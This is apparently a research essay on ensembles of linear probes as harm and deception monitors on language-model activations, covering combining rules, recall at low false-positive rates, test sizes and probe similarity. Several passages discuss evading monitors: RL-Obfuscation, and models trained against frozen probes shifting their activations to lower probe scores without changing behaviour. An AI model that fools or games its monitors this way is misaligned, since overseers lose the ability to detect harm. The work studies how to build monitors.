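Suppose two probes have separations of 3 and 1 and a score correlation of 0.65. Their plain average has a separation of 2.20, which is worse than the better probe alone. The best combination has a separation of 3.25 and gives the weaker probe a negative weight. The weaker probe's score shares much of the better probe's noise but has little of the signal, so subtracting part of it removes noise from the better probe's score. Finding such weights requires labelled texts, and the resulting combination is itself a single linear probe.

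Hays found that the groups' performance rose with their size and fell with the correlation between members, as the formula predicts. Larger groups also fell further short of ideal performance.

### Why forced diversity can weaken the members

A standard result in ensemble theory describes the same trade-off without assuming bell curves. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the squared error of an average is

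ensemble error = mean error of the members − ambiguity

The ambiguity is the mean squared difference between each member's output and the average output. Suppose the correct output is 1 and two members output 0.4 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.20. The average output is 0.6, so the ambiguity is 0.04 and the ensemble's squared error is 0.16.

An averaged ensemble's error is therefore never higher than the average error of its members. It can still be higher than the best member's error, as in this example, where the better model has an error of only 0.04. More disagreement helps only if it does not raise the members' average error by as much. In one experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby made five networks disagree more by leaving a different 40 of the 200 training examples out of each network's training. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network trained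 on all 200. In other experiments, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks, adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement between the networks' predictions. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but worsened ensembles of large ones, and penalising it did little or no harm to the large ones. They also compared over 1,000 ensembles and found that combining different types of network improved performance slightly, while using stronger networks improved it much more, even though the stronger networks disagreed less.

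This happens because most of a strong network's predictions are already correct and confident. If two networks each give a harmful text a 0.99 probability of being harmful, they can disagree much only if one lowers its estimate, perhaps to 0.60. The average probability then falls to 0.795, and the ensemble's cross-entropy loss on that text rises from 0.01 to 0.23. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) notes that penalties of this kind affect all predictions, whether or not they are correct.

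It isn't clear whether encouraging diversity would help or hurt linear probes. They are very small models, which suggests it would help, but they read features from a very large one and often classify most texts correctly, which suggests it would hurt. Abe and colleagues also left out methods that push the weights apart instead of the predictions, such as the orthogonality penalty. Two probes can satisfy this penalty by differing along dimensions that hardly affect their scores, in which case it neither helps nor hurts.

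*Truth Forest* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It trained orthogonal probes on language-model activations to find directions related to truthfulness. Fewer probes remained effective as the orthogonality constraint became stronger, but the effective ones performed about equally well in their different directions.

The averaging formula gives how much weaker each probe can become before lowering the correlation stops helping the ensemble. For 16 probes, lowering the score correlation from 0.65 to 0.25 raises the gain from 1.22 to 1.84. The average then improves as long as each probe keeps more than about two thirds of its earlier separation, for example above 2.0 if it started at 3. The average still cannot exceed the separation of the best single linear probe.

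### What the maximum rule can do

The maximum rule avoids this limit because it is not linear. A single probe divides activation space with one flat boundary, a hyperplane, and every text on one side (a half-space) counts as benign. Under the maximum rule, a text counts as benign only if every probe scores it below the threshold, so the benign region is the intersection of *N* half-spaces. With enough probes, this region can enclose the benign texts on many sides, which a single boundary cannot do.

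In the simplest example, harmful texts lie on both sides of the benign ones. Suppose the benign texts are centred on zero along some direction, and half of the harmful texts are centred 4 standard deviations above zero and half 4 below. At 0.5% FPR, a single probe pointing up catches 92% of the upper group and almost none of the lower one, or about 46% overall. If we add a probe pointing down and flag a text when either probe fires, we catch 88% of each group at the same overall FPR. Averaging the two probes does not work, because their weights cancel and every text gets the same score.

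An orthogonality penalty on the absolute cosine similarity would discourage this pair of probes because it treats opposite directions as duplicates. That is reasonable for an average but not for the maximum rule.

The maximum rule cannot flag a harmful text whose activation lies between those of benign texts without also flagging at least one of those benign texts. The activations it leaves unflagged form an intersection of half-spaces, which contains every point that lies between two of its points.

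### The cost of a higher threshold

Each added probe gives a benign text another chance to be wrongly flagged. If *N* probes have independent scores on benign texts and each wrongly flags a share *p* of them, together they flag a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Keeping this total at 0.5% requires a higher threshold for each probe as *N* grows. The last column shows the recall for a kind of harm that raises one probe's score by 4 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged.

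| Number of probes | FPR allowed per probe | Threshold in standard deviations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.031% | 3.42 | 72% |
| 128 | 0.0039% | 3.95 | 52% |

The threshold needs to rise less when the probes are positively correlated, because the same benign texts then trigger several of them. Identical probes need no increase, but they also catch nothing that one probe would miss. An evaluator can account for any correlation by taking the highest of the *N* rescaled scores as a single score and setting the threshold that 0.5% of benign texts exceed. This threshold is still further out in each probe's tail than a single probe's would be, so probes that occasionally give benign texts extreme scores need a larger increase than the table suggests.

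### When harm has one direction, and when it has many

Whether the extra coverage outweighs this drawback depends on how harmful texts are arranged. In a hypothetical example, 16 probes are at right angles to one another, and activations vary equally and independently in every direction. Every harmful text lies 4 standard deviations from the benign mean, and the total FPR is 0.5%.

In the first case, all harm lies along one probe's direction. That probe alone catches 92% of harmful texts. The maximum rule catches 72%, because the other 15 probes contribute only false alarms and force a higher threshold.

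In the second case, harm splits into 16 equally common and unrelated kinds, each of which raises the score of a different probe. A single probe that points along one kind catches 92% of that kind and almost none of the rest, or about 6% of all harmful texts. A single probe that points equally towards all 16 has a separation of only 1 for each kind and also catches about 6%. The best compromise catches about 8%. The maximum rule still catches 72%, because every harmful text strongly raises the score of one of its probes.

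The advantage changes sides quickly, as intermediate cases show.

| Equally common kinds of harm | Best single probe | Maximum rule with 16 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 72% |
| 2 | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | 30% | 72% |
| 16 | 8% | 72% |

These figures assume that the probes point along the kinds of harm, which orthogonality alone does not ensure. Suppose all harm again lies in one direction, but that direction is equally close to all 16 probes, so each has a separation of 1. The maximum rule then catches 12% of harmful texts, because no single score stands out. Averaging the 16 scores restores the full separation of 4 and catches 92%. If the harm instead raises only one of the 16 scores, averaging dilutes the increase and catches 6%. The same orthogonal probes can therefore catch most harmful texts or very few, depending on the combining rule and the direction of the harm.

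Statisticians know this as the difference between sparse and spread-out signals. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies how to detect that a few of many measured effects differ from zero. A test based on the largest effect works well when very few effects are present, but a test that pools all the effects is better when the signal is spread over many of them. In between, for some signal strengths, the largest effect gives almost no information, but a test called higher criticism, which counts how many effects exceed each of a range of thresholds, still succeeds. These results hold in the limit of very large numbers of effects, so they don't establish which rule suits 16 probes, but they suggest that an ensemble could use more than its average or highest score.

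### Training probes for the maximum rule

Training probes with identical labels and an orthogonality penalty does not particularly encourage them to detect different kinds of harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) trains them to do so. It describes the benign region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides, where each side is the boundary of one probe. Training assigns each unsafe text to one boundary, as in the sixteen-probe detector described earlier. Different sides came to specialise in different kinds of harm, even though the labels were only safe and unsafe.

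A small network layer first transforms the activation, and the polytope's boundaries are flat in that transformed space. Even with this layer, Chen and colleagues found the polytope less accurate than an ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters on three language models. Its accuracy was 91.2% against the network's 97.3% on Llama2-7B, 90.8% against 92.9% on Ministral-8B, and 84.0% against 87.6% on Qwen2-1.5B. If a single flat boundary is too simple, intersecting several is one remedy, but not necessarily the best.

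Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, studied how many boundaries such a detector needs. They trained a separate polytope for each of 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers. For some categories, including discrimination and violence, adding boundaries did not improve accuracy. The number of boundaries an average unsafe text crossed grew in proportion to the total, so the new boundaries mostly duplicated the old ones.

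When the first layer was replaced with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero, two boundaries became the best choice for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracies there were roughly 95% to 99%. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the version with fewer boundaries was sometimes less accurate. For the child-abuse category, accuracy was 93.1% with five boundaries and random starting directions, but 83.3% with two boundaries and the autoencoder.

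According to Uehara and colleagues, the original polytope, which covered all 14 categories at once, needed about 30 to 40 boundaries before its accuracy levelled off. That is close to the 28 that two boundaries per category would give. The match weakly suggests that each kind of harm needs few directions and that different kinds need different ones, but the two studies used different features. We can't infer recall at a low FPR from either result, because accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally.

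In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, however, a single linear probe distinguished harmful from benign activations about as well as a 16-sided polytope that also had a non-linear first layer. Both were trained on 750 harmful and 750 benign BeaverTails answers and compared before any fine-tuning of the language models. Much of the harm in that dataset therefore seems to share a direction that one probe can find, as in the first toy case. But the test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, so the comparison does not show whether the extra sides would help with kinds of harm that were rare or absent in training.

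## Does recall at low false-positive rates rise as probes are added?

Few experiments compare one well-trained probe with an ensemble on the same activations and report recall at a low false-positive rate (FPR). *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) reports a test on Llama 3 8B with 300 harmful and 300 benign texts. Ensembles of 16, 64 and 128 probes trained with an orthogonality penalty had 88%, 89% and 89% recall at 0.5% FPR. Cosine similarities were 0.6 to 0.7, and effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions the probe directions use) rose with the number of probes. The paper gives no result for a single probe.

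Recall can be nearly flat between 16 and 128 probes whether the ensemble gains a lot over one probe or nothing. In the earlier averaging example with a score correlation of 0.65, recall was 66% for one probe, 86% for 16 and 87% for 128. The results for 16 to 128 probes could look much the same if a single well-trained probe already caught 88% of harmful texts. The rise from 88% to 89% is about three harmful texts.

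### How large must a gain be before a test can detect it?

Measured recall at a fixed FPR depends partly on which harmful and benign texts happen to be in the test. If a detector catches 88% of 300 harmful texts, the standard error from the harmful texts alone is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 300), or 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends almost 4 points in each direction.

Setting the threshold on the benign texts usually causes a larger error. An FPR of 0.5% on 300 benign texts would mean one and a half false alarms, so the evaluator has to allow either one or two. With one false alarm in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

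An error in the FPR matters because recall changes steeply with the FPR when the FPR is low. Suppose a detector's scores follow the bell-curve model and its recall is 88% at exactly 0.5% FPR, which corresponds to a separation of 3.75. The same detector catches 51% of harmful texts if the evaluator's threshold actually gives an FPR of 0.01%, and 95% if it gives 1.8%. The table shows how these ranges narrow with more benign texts.

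| Benign texts in the test | False alarms allowed | 95% range for the true FPR | Recall across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.01% to 1.8% | 51% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16% to 1.2% | 79% to 93% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.37% to 0.66% | 86% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.46% to 0.55% | 87% to 89% |

The last column leaves out the error from the harmful texts, so the full uncertainty is larger. If each ensemble's result could independently be off by this much, a one-point difference between two ensembles is not evidence that either is better.

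### Comparing two detectors on the same texts

When two detectors score the same texts, they share part of this error. For example, an unusually easy set of harmful texts raises the recall of both but hardly affects the difference between them. A paired comparison therefore counts only the texts on which the detectors disagree.

Suppose one probe catches 264 of 300 harmful texts, and an ensemble catches the same 264 plus three more. If the two detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so all three would favour the same detector a quarter of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the ensemble would need to catch at least six extra texts and miss none that the single probe catches, so the smallest gain that could pass this test is two percentage points.

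The ensemble and the single probe usually each catch some harmful texts that the other misses. If they disagree on 5% of harmful texts, a one-point gain in recall means the ensemble alone catches 3% and the single probe alone catches 2%. A paired test would need about 3,900 harmful texts to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain. Testing them on separate samples would take about 16,000 harmful texts for each detector.

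These figures assume that the thresholds are exact, which requires even more benign texts. In the example above, an error of 0.1 points in the FPR changes recall by about 1.4 points. If both detectors read their thresholds from the same benign texts, the errors cancel to the extent that they raise the same false alarms. Suppose each flags 0.5% of *n* benign texts and half of its false alarms are also false alarms for the other. Exactly one of the two detectors then flags another 0.5% of benign texts, and the 95% margin of error on the difference in recall is

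1.96 × 13.8 × √(0.005 / *n*)

where 13.8 is the slope of recall against FPR at this point. The margin falls to one percentage point at about 37,000 benign texts. If the detectors share four fifths of their false alarms, about 15,000 are enough. An 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain takes roughly twice as many in either case, even with unlimited harmful texts.

Benign texts are easy to collect in these numbers because nearly all real traffic is benign. At the earlier base rate, 100,000 requests contain about ten harmful ones, while a detector at 0.5% FPR raises 500 false alarms. Evaluators could therefore set thresholds on unlabelled traffic with little error, if it resembles the traffic the detector will face later.

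Evaluators can calculate the uncertainty without the bell-curve model by resampling the test texts with replacement several thousand times, each time resetting both thresholds and recomputing the difference in recall. This accounts only for the choice of test texts. To find out whether a gain depends on the training texts or random seed, they also have to retrain both detectors with different texts or seeds.

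### Ensembles as training targets

Two studies compare one probe with many on the same activations, but they mostly measure what happens when researchers train a language model against the probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses either one probe or 16 per layer. Before any fine-tuning, one linear probe and 16 probes with a non-linear first layer detected harm about equally well. The study's other comparisons are of the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

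The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. In each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts. Training then changed the model to bring every probe's score for every answer token below −1. A second term in the loss kept the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions close to the original.

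The experiment compared three ways of treating the probes. Frozen probes stayed the same, updated probes were trained further after each change to the model, and retrained probes were trained from scratch each time. Another language model then graded the answers to 40 new harmful requests, giving higher scores to more harmful answers. The original models scored 0.73 (Mistral) and 0.76 (Llama).

| Model | Treatment of the probes | Score after training against one linear probe | Score after training against 16 non-linear probes |
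|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mistral | Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama | Frozen | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama | Updated | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama | Retrained | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The 16 probes gave less harmful models than one probe did in three of the six comparisons and more harmful models in the other three. Their advantage with updated probes also appeared when the researchers attacked the Llama model. When they added an optimised string of tokens to each request, the score was 0.07 with 16 probes and 0.13 with one. When they forced the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase, the scores were 0.07 and 0.14.

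The table changes both the number and the kind of probes, so it cannot show which mattered. An ablation, which varies one part of a method while holding the rest fixed, helps to separate them. The researchers trained Mistral against 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 non-linear probes, updating the probes after each step, and plotted the model's harmfulness against its performance on general tests for each number. The six curves overlapped, though 64 probes did slightly better than the others. A single linear probe performed comparably. Updating the probes during training mattered much more than their number.

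A model can also get a low harmfulness score without recognising more harm. The models trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and they often wrote garbled text or reinterpreted the request. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken fajitas.

The results for honesty are more favourable to using several probes. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. They then tested whether the model, under pressure from the prompt, contradicted beliefs that it stated when asked neutrally. It was honest on 47% of the test prompts before training, 63% after training against one linear probe per layer, 75% with 16 linear probes per layer, and 70% with 16 non-linear probes per layer.

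The 63% and 75% results both come from linear probes, so non-linearity cannot explain the difference. With 100 test prompts, the 12-point gap is a little under two standard errors if the results come from separate samples. A paired analysis of the same prompts might be more precise. The researchers also used this test to select the most honest version of each model, which tends to inflate all the scores.

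An ensemble could be a better training target without being a better detector. A model can lower one linear probe's scores by shifting all its activations along that probe's direction, without changing its behaviour. This happened with the frozen probes, where both harmful and benign activations moved towards the benign side and the two classes remained separable. Sixteen probes impose more conditions on the activations, which might make it harder for the model to lower the probes' scores without changing its behaviour.

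Wehner and Fritz found less benefit from training against several probes, although their ten probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, to reply less toxically to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers scored the replies with either one probe or the average probability from ten, then trained the model to favour the lowest-scoring reply to each comment over the highest-scoring one.

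Before training, 23% of the model's replies to 100 new comments were toxic. After training, 14% were toxic with one probe and 15% with ten, a difference of one reply. Training with an ordinary text classifier instead of probes lowered the rate to 11%.

Other probes detected toxicity better in the language model trained with ten probes than in the one trained with a single probe. Probes held out of training had an AUROC of 0.994 on the ten-probe model and 0.938 on the one-probe model, and newly trained probes had 0.992 and 0.926. These results compare two language models, each monitored by separate single probes, so they don't show whether ten probes together detect toxicity better than one.

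These results are also uncertain because they come from only one random seed. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 replies, of which only about 15 are toxic, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.94 is about 0.05, close to the difference between the two versions.

The advantage did not appear with a second training method, in which the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty discouraged activations that the probes classified as toxic. Imitation alone raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty limited the share to 35%, whether it used one probe or ten. Newly trained probes had an AUROC of 0.973 on the model trained with one probe and 0.957 on the model trained with ten.

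That method used the ten probes in turn, one at a time. Wehner and Fritz chose this after comparing it with averaging the probes at four penalty strengths. On average, 35% of replies were toxic when using the probes in turn and 39% when averaging them. Wehner and Fritz concluded that ensembles are largely unnecessary when developers can retrain their probes on the new model.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by contrast, a new linear probe performed slightly worse after the model was trained against 16 probes than after it was trained against one updated probe. Its AUROC was 0.85 rather than 0.87 on Mistral, and 0.87 rather than 0.90 on Llama. Together, the studies give no consistent evidence that training against more probes keeps harmful behaviour easier to detect.

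### Ensembles built without labels

Large ensembles have a different purpose when researchers have no labels for the task. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, combined 128 or 256 probes to judge whether claims were true or computer commands were safe. They measured detection by accuracy and AUROC, but not by recall at a low false-positive rate.

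As in Contrast-Consistent Search, a language model reads each question with a positive and with a negative answer. A probe scores the difference between the two activations along its direction. The researchers used either random directions or principal components, which are the directions along which these differences vary most across the training examples. They then combined the scores in one of two ways:

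- **Consensus weighting** adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. Reversing the sign of a disagreeing probe stops the probes from cancelling one another.
- **Easy-task weighting** tests each probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The weights rise exponentially with AUROC on this task, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

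Both methods produce a weighted sum, which is in effect a single linear probe. The experiment therefore tests whether combining many arbitrary directions without labels produces a useful one.

The ensembles helped in some cases. One test used political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the prompt asked whether each statement was correct. Only the ensembles of principal-component probes gave answers that followed correctness at least as closely as political leaning. But most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on mathematical solutions when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them.

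For malicious commands, one simple probe did better than the ensembles. Canavan and colleagues tested training sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. A single probe trained with labels on the number-comparison task had an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, while none of the other unsupervised or easy-task methods exceeded 0.75. The same approach reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. They concluded that ensembles only partly solve the problems they studied. Because they used 128 or 256 probes, their results don't show whether a handful would have done as well.

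### Probes at several layers

Adding probes at other layers gives a detector information that more probes on the same layer could not provide. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) reports that combining layers improved deception detection, raising AUROC by 29% on the Insider Trading test and by 78% on the Harm-Pressure Knowledge test.

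The ensembles reached AUROCs of 0.953 and 0.91 on these tests. If the gains are relative to a single-layer probe, that probe's AUROCs were about 0.74 and 0.51, so it did little better than guessing on the second test. Nordby and colleagues found that the best layer varied with the model and task across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters, and that the direction associated with deception rotated gradually from layer to layer. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a poor choice of layer.

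*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) provides the more relevant evidence for harm detection because it reports recall at low FPRs. Sim and Park tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on prompts from seven safety benchmarks, using three random train-test splits. Every probe read the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model began to answer.

The linear ensemble trains a logistic regression at each layer, then uses another logistic regression to weight the scores. Geometry-Lite adds two more scores per layer. One compares the activation's distances from the mean safe and mean unsafe activations, and the other compares its distances from nearby safe and unsafe training examples. Geometry-Lite then computes 39 numbers that summarise how all three scores vary across the layers, and a final logistic regression combines them.

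The table gives average recall. The harder subset consists of three benchmarks based on real user messages, human labels or human preferences.

| Test set and FPR | Best single layer | Linear probes at all layers | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, 1% | 34.1% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| All benchmarks, 3% | 56.4% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| All benchmarks, 5% | 68.6% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Harder subset, 1% | 20.0% | 18.7% | 20.6% |
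| Harder subset, 3% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 38.0% |

At 3% and 5% FPR on all the benchmarks, the linear ensemble had higher average recall than the best single layer on all nine models. This consistency makes a real gain likely, although the nine results are not independent because the models were tested on the same prompts. At 1% FPR, the ensemble was ahead on seven models. Geometry-Lite had higher average recall at that rate, but it did worse than the best single layer on all three Gemma models. On the harder subset at 1% FPR, the gain almost disappeared.

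Using more layers does not by itself raise recall. Sim and Park also tested an ensemble whose probe at each layer points along the difference between the class means. On all the benchmarks, its recall at 1% FPR was 28.0%, below the 34.1% of the best single layer.

This ensemble did much better when the researchers trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. Its average AUROC was 0.889, the same as the linear ensemble's, while the best single layer had 0.842. Multiple layers can therefore help with unfamiliar prompts, and the probes that work best on familiar prompts don't necessarily have an advantage on unfamiliar ones.

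The linear ensemble's gain over the best layer shows that the other layers contain additional useful information. It does not show that several probes are better than one, because a single linear probe reading every layer could produce the same scores.

### Changing how token scores are combined

Researchers can also raise recall at a low FPR without adding probes. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* by changing how one linear probe combines its token scores during training. They wanted to reduce false alarms on benign scientific conversations, which often contain the same technical terms as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons.

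The existing method averages the scores of each run of 16 tokens, then gives the most weight to the runs with the highest averages. A few technical terms can therefore determine the result. The new method makes two changes to training:

1. It takes the mean of the eight highest-scoring runs, so that one isolated peak has less influence.
2. It penalises uneven scores within benign conversations, which discourages the probe from reacting strongly to individual terms. Harmful conversations are exempt, because a harmful request and its later elaboration may be far apart.

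The changes raised recall at 1% FPR by a relative 36% over strong earlier methods. Because recall cannot exceed 100%, the baseline must have caught less than 74% of harmful conversations at that rate. The baseline's AUROC was already 0.974, and the new method closed 31% of the gap to 1, reaching about 0.982.

One of the test sets contains about 7,000 harmful and 11,000 benign conversations, so about 110 benign conversations score above the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, a much narrower range than 300 benign texts could give.

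He and colleagues found smaller gains elsewhere, using the same kind of log-scale average of recall as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. On chemical-weapons conversations, the new method beat the earlier 16-token method by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the language model. On the six high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, it beat that method by only 0.3 to 1.1 points and scored up to 1.4 points below the best alternative. The high-stakes texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons conversations, which leaves less opportunity to combine evidence across a text. He and colleagues also suggest that the broader and less precise definition of "high-stakes" limited the gain.

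## What does the cosine similarity between two probes tell us?

The cosine similarity between two probes measures how similar their weights are, but an ensemble's benefit depends on how similar their scores are. Two probes can flag the same texts even if they are nearly at right angles, or make unrelated errors even if they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.7 that Gupta and Jenner reported for their ensembles are therefore weak evidence by themselves about whether the extra probes were useful.

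### Is 0.65 high or low?

For two probes with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂,

cosine similarity = (*w*₁ · *w*₂) / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖)

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of a weight vector. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the effect of the angle, and a value of 0.65 corresponds to about 49 degrees.

A cosine similarity of 0.65 would be unremarkable in three dimensions, where 35% of random pairs of directions have a value above 0.65 or below −0.65. But activations have thousands of dimensions, and random directions in such spaces are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution for *m* dimensions, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/*m*. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 99.7% of random pairs fall within ±0.047. A cosine similarity of 0.65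 is more than 40 standard deviations from zero, so it indicates strong overlap. We should expect a value near zero from two unrelated directions.

Random directions are a less important baseline than probes trained on the same labels with no attempt to make them different. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retrained logistic-regression probes 20 times for each of 18 combinations of model and dataset, leaving out a random 20% of the training texts each time. The median cosine similarity between retrained probes was 0.90 when they tuned the L2 penalty and 0.81 when they kept it fixed. By that standard, 0.65 is rather low. But Wehner and Fritz's probes, which were trained on only 500 texts each and without an orthogonality penalty, had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. To show the effect of a penalty, researchers need to report the cosine similarity that the same training gives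 without it.

Small datasets can make the cosine similarity between two probes very low. In *Research note*, Winninger (2025) studied the directions that reasoning models use to represent refusal and found that probes trained from different random seeds had lower cosine similarities than expected. Winninger later attributed most of this to the original dataset, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity.

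Two probes that learn exactly the same thing can have a cosine similarity well below 1 because their weights started from different random values. Gradient training adds multiples of the training activations to the weights, so 120 examples can change the weights in at most 120 dimensions. If activations have 4,096 entries, the weights in the other dimensions, of which there are at least 3,976, keep their random starting values unless an L2 penalty shrinks them. Suppose the learned part of each probe's weight vector is as long as the random part. The learned parts are identical and the random parts are nearly at right angles, so the cosine similarity is about 0.5.

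### Why weights are hard to interpret

A probe can have large weights on entries that hardly affect its scores, as the earlier example of a constant entry showed. These weights can dominate the plain cosine because it doesn't account for how much each entry varies.

Large weights can also be useful on entries that contain no information about harm. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why, using brain recordings, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel records a signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only that interference. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

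In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between the classes. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel without signal gets twice as much weight as the other. These weights raise the correlation between the classifier's output and the class label to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first channel alone.

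Haufe and colleagues distinguish these weights from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. To get the pattern, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair. For the second example,

first entry: 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

second entry: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern is nonzero only in the first channel, which contains the whole signal. Weights and pattern point in the same direction for every possible probe only if the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

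The same difference appears in neural networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added known features to images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, to measure each feature's true direction in a network's activations. At every convolutional layer of one image network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were, even though the weights separated the classes better. So two good probes for the same feature can have different weights because they cancel different kinds of noise. Comparing patterns doesn't show whether an ensemble is useful either, because with two classes, Pahde and colleagues compute the pattern as the difference between the class means, which is the same for all probes trained on the same texts and labels.

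### Counting each dimension by how much it varies

The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, compares the effects of the weights on the scores:

weighted cosine = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

To compute *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂, we multiply each weight of the first probe by each weight of the second and by the covariance of the two entries they apply to, then add up the products. If all entries are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the formula reduces to the plain cosine.

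The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, because each score is a weighted sum of the same entries. The two terms under the square root are the variances of the scores. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores over the texts the covariance matrix Σ describes. If Σ is the covariance within one class, such as benign texts, the weighted cosine is the score correlation *ρ* that determines how much averaging helps.

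Two examples with three uncorrelated entries show how far the measures can diverge.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one probe | (1, 3, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Weights of the other | (1, 0, 3) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Variances of the entries | (100, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.01, 10, 10) |
| Plain cosine | 1/10 = 0.10 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Weighted cosine | 100/100.9 = 0.99 | 0.09/10.09 = 0.01 |

In the first pair, the probes share only the first entry, where both have a small weight, but that entry accounts for nearly all the variation in their scores. In the second pair, the shared entry has a large weight but hardly varies, so each probe's score depends mostly on an entry where the other has zero weight.

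If each of these probes has a separation of 3, its recall is 66% at 0.5% FPR in the bell-curve model. Averaging the first pair raises recall to 67%, while averaging the second raises it to 95%. An orthogonality penalty on the weights would leave the first pair almost unchanged, even though its probes make nearly the same errors, and would push the second pair apart, even though their errors already differ.

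### Penalising similar scores

A penalty that targets errors has to use the scores. One version keeps the prediction loss and replaces the orthogonality penalty with

*λ* × mean of *ρᵢⱼ* over all pairs

where *ρᵢⱼ* is the correlation between the scores of probes *i* and *j* over texts of the same class in the training batch. The classes have to stay separate, because otherwise the penalty would discourage both probes from scoring harmful texts above benign ones. This version needs no absolute value. If two probes each detect harm and have negatively correlated errors, averaging them cancels even more noise than if the errors were independent.

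The maximum rule works best when probes miss different harmful texts but raise the same false alarms, so it needs a different penalty, which should reduce the correlation between probes only over harmful texts.

Unlike the penalty on weights, a penalty on scores cannot succeed cheaply if the probes are already close to optimal. Suppose the ensemble's members are equally good and each keeps a share *k* of the best linear probe's separation. Since their average can't beat the best linear probe, the averaging formula gives

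mean score correlation ≥ (*N* *k*² − 1) / (*N* − 1)

The table applies this to 16 probes when the best linear probe has 88% recall at 0.5% FPR.

| Share of the best separation that each probe keeps | Recall of each probe alone | Lowest possible mean score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 0.98 |
| 95% | 84% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 52% | 0.46 |

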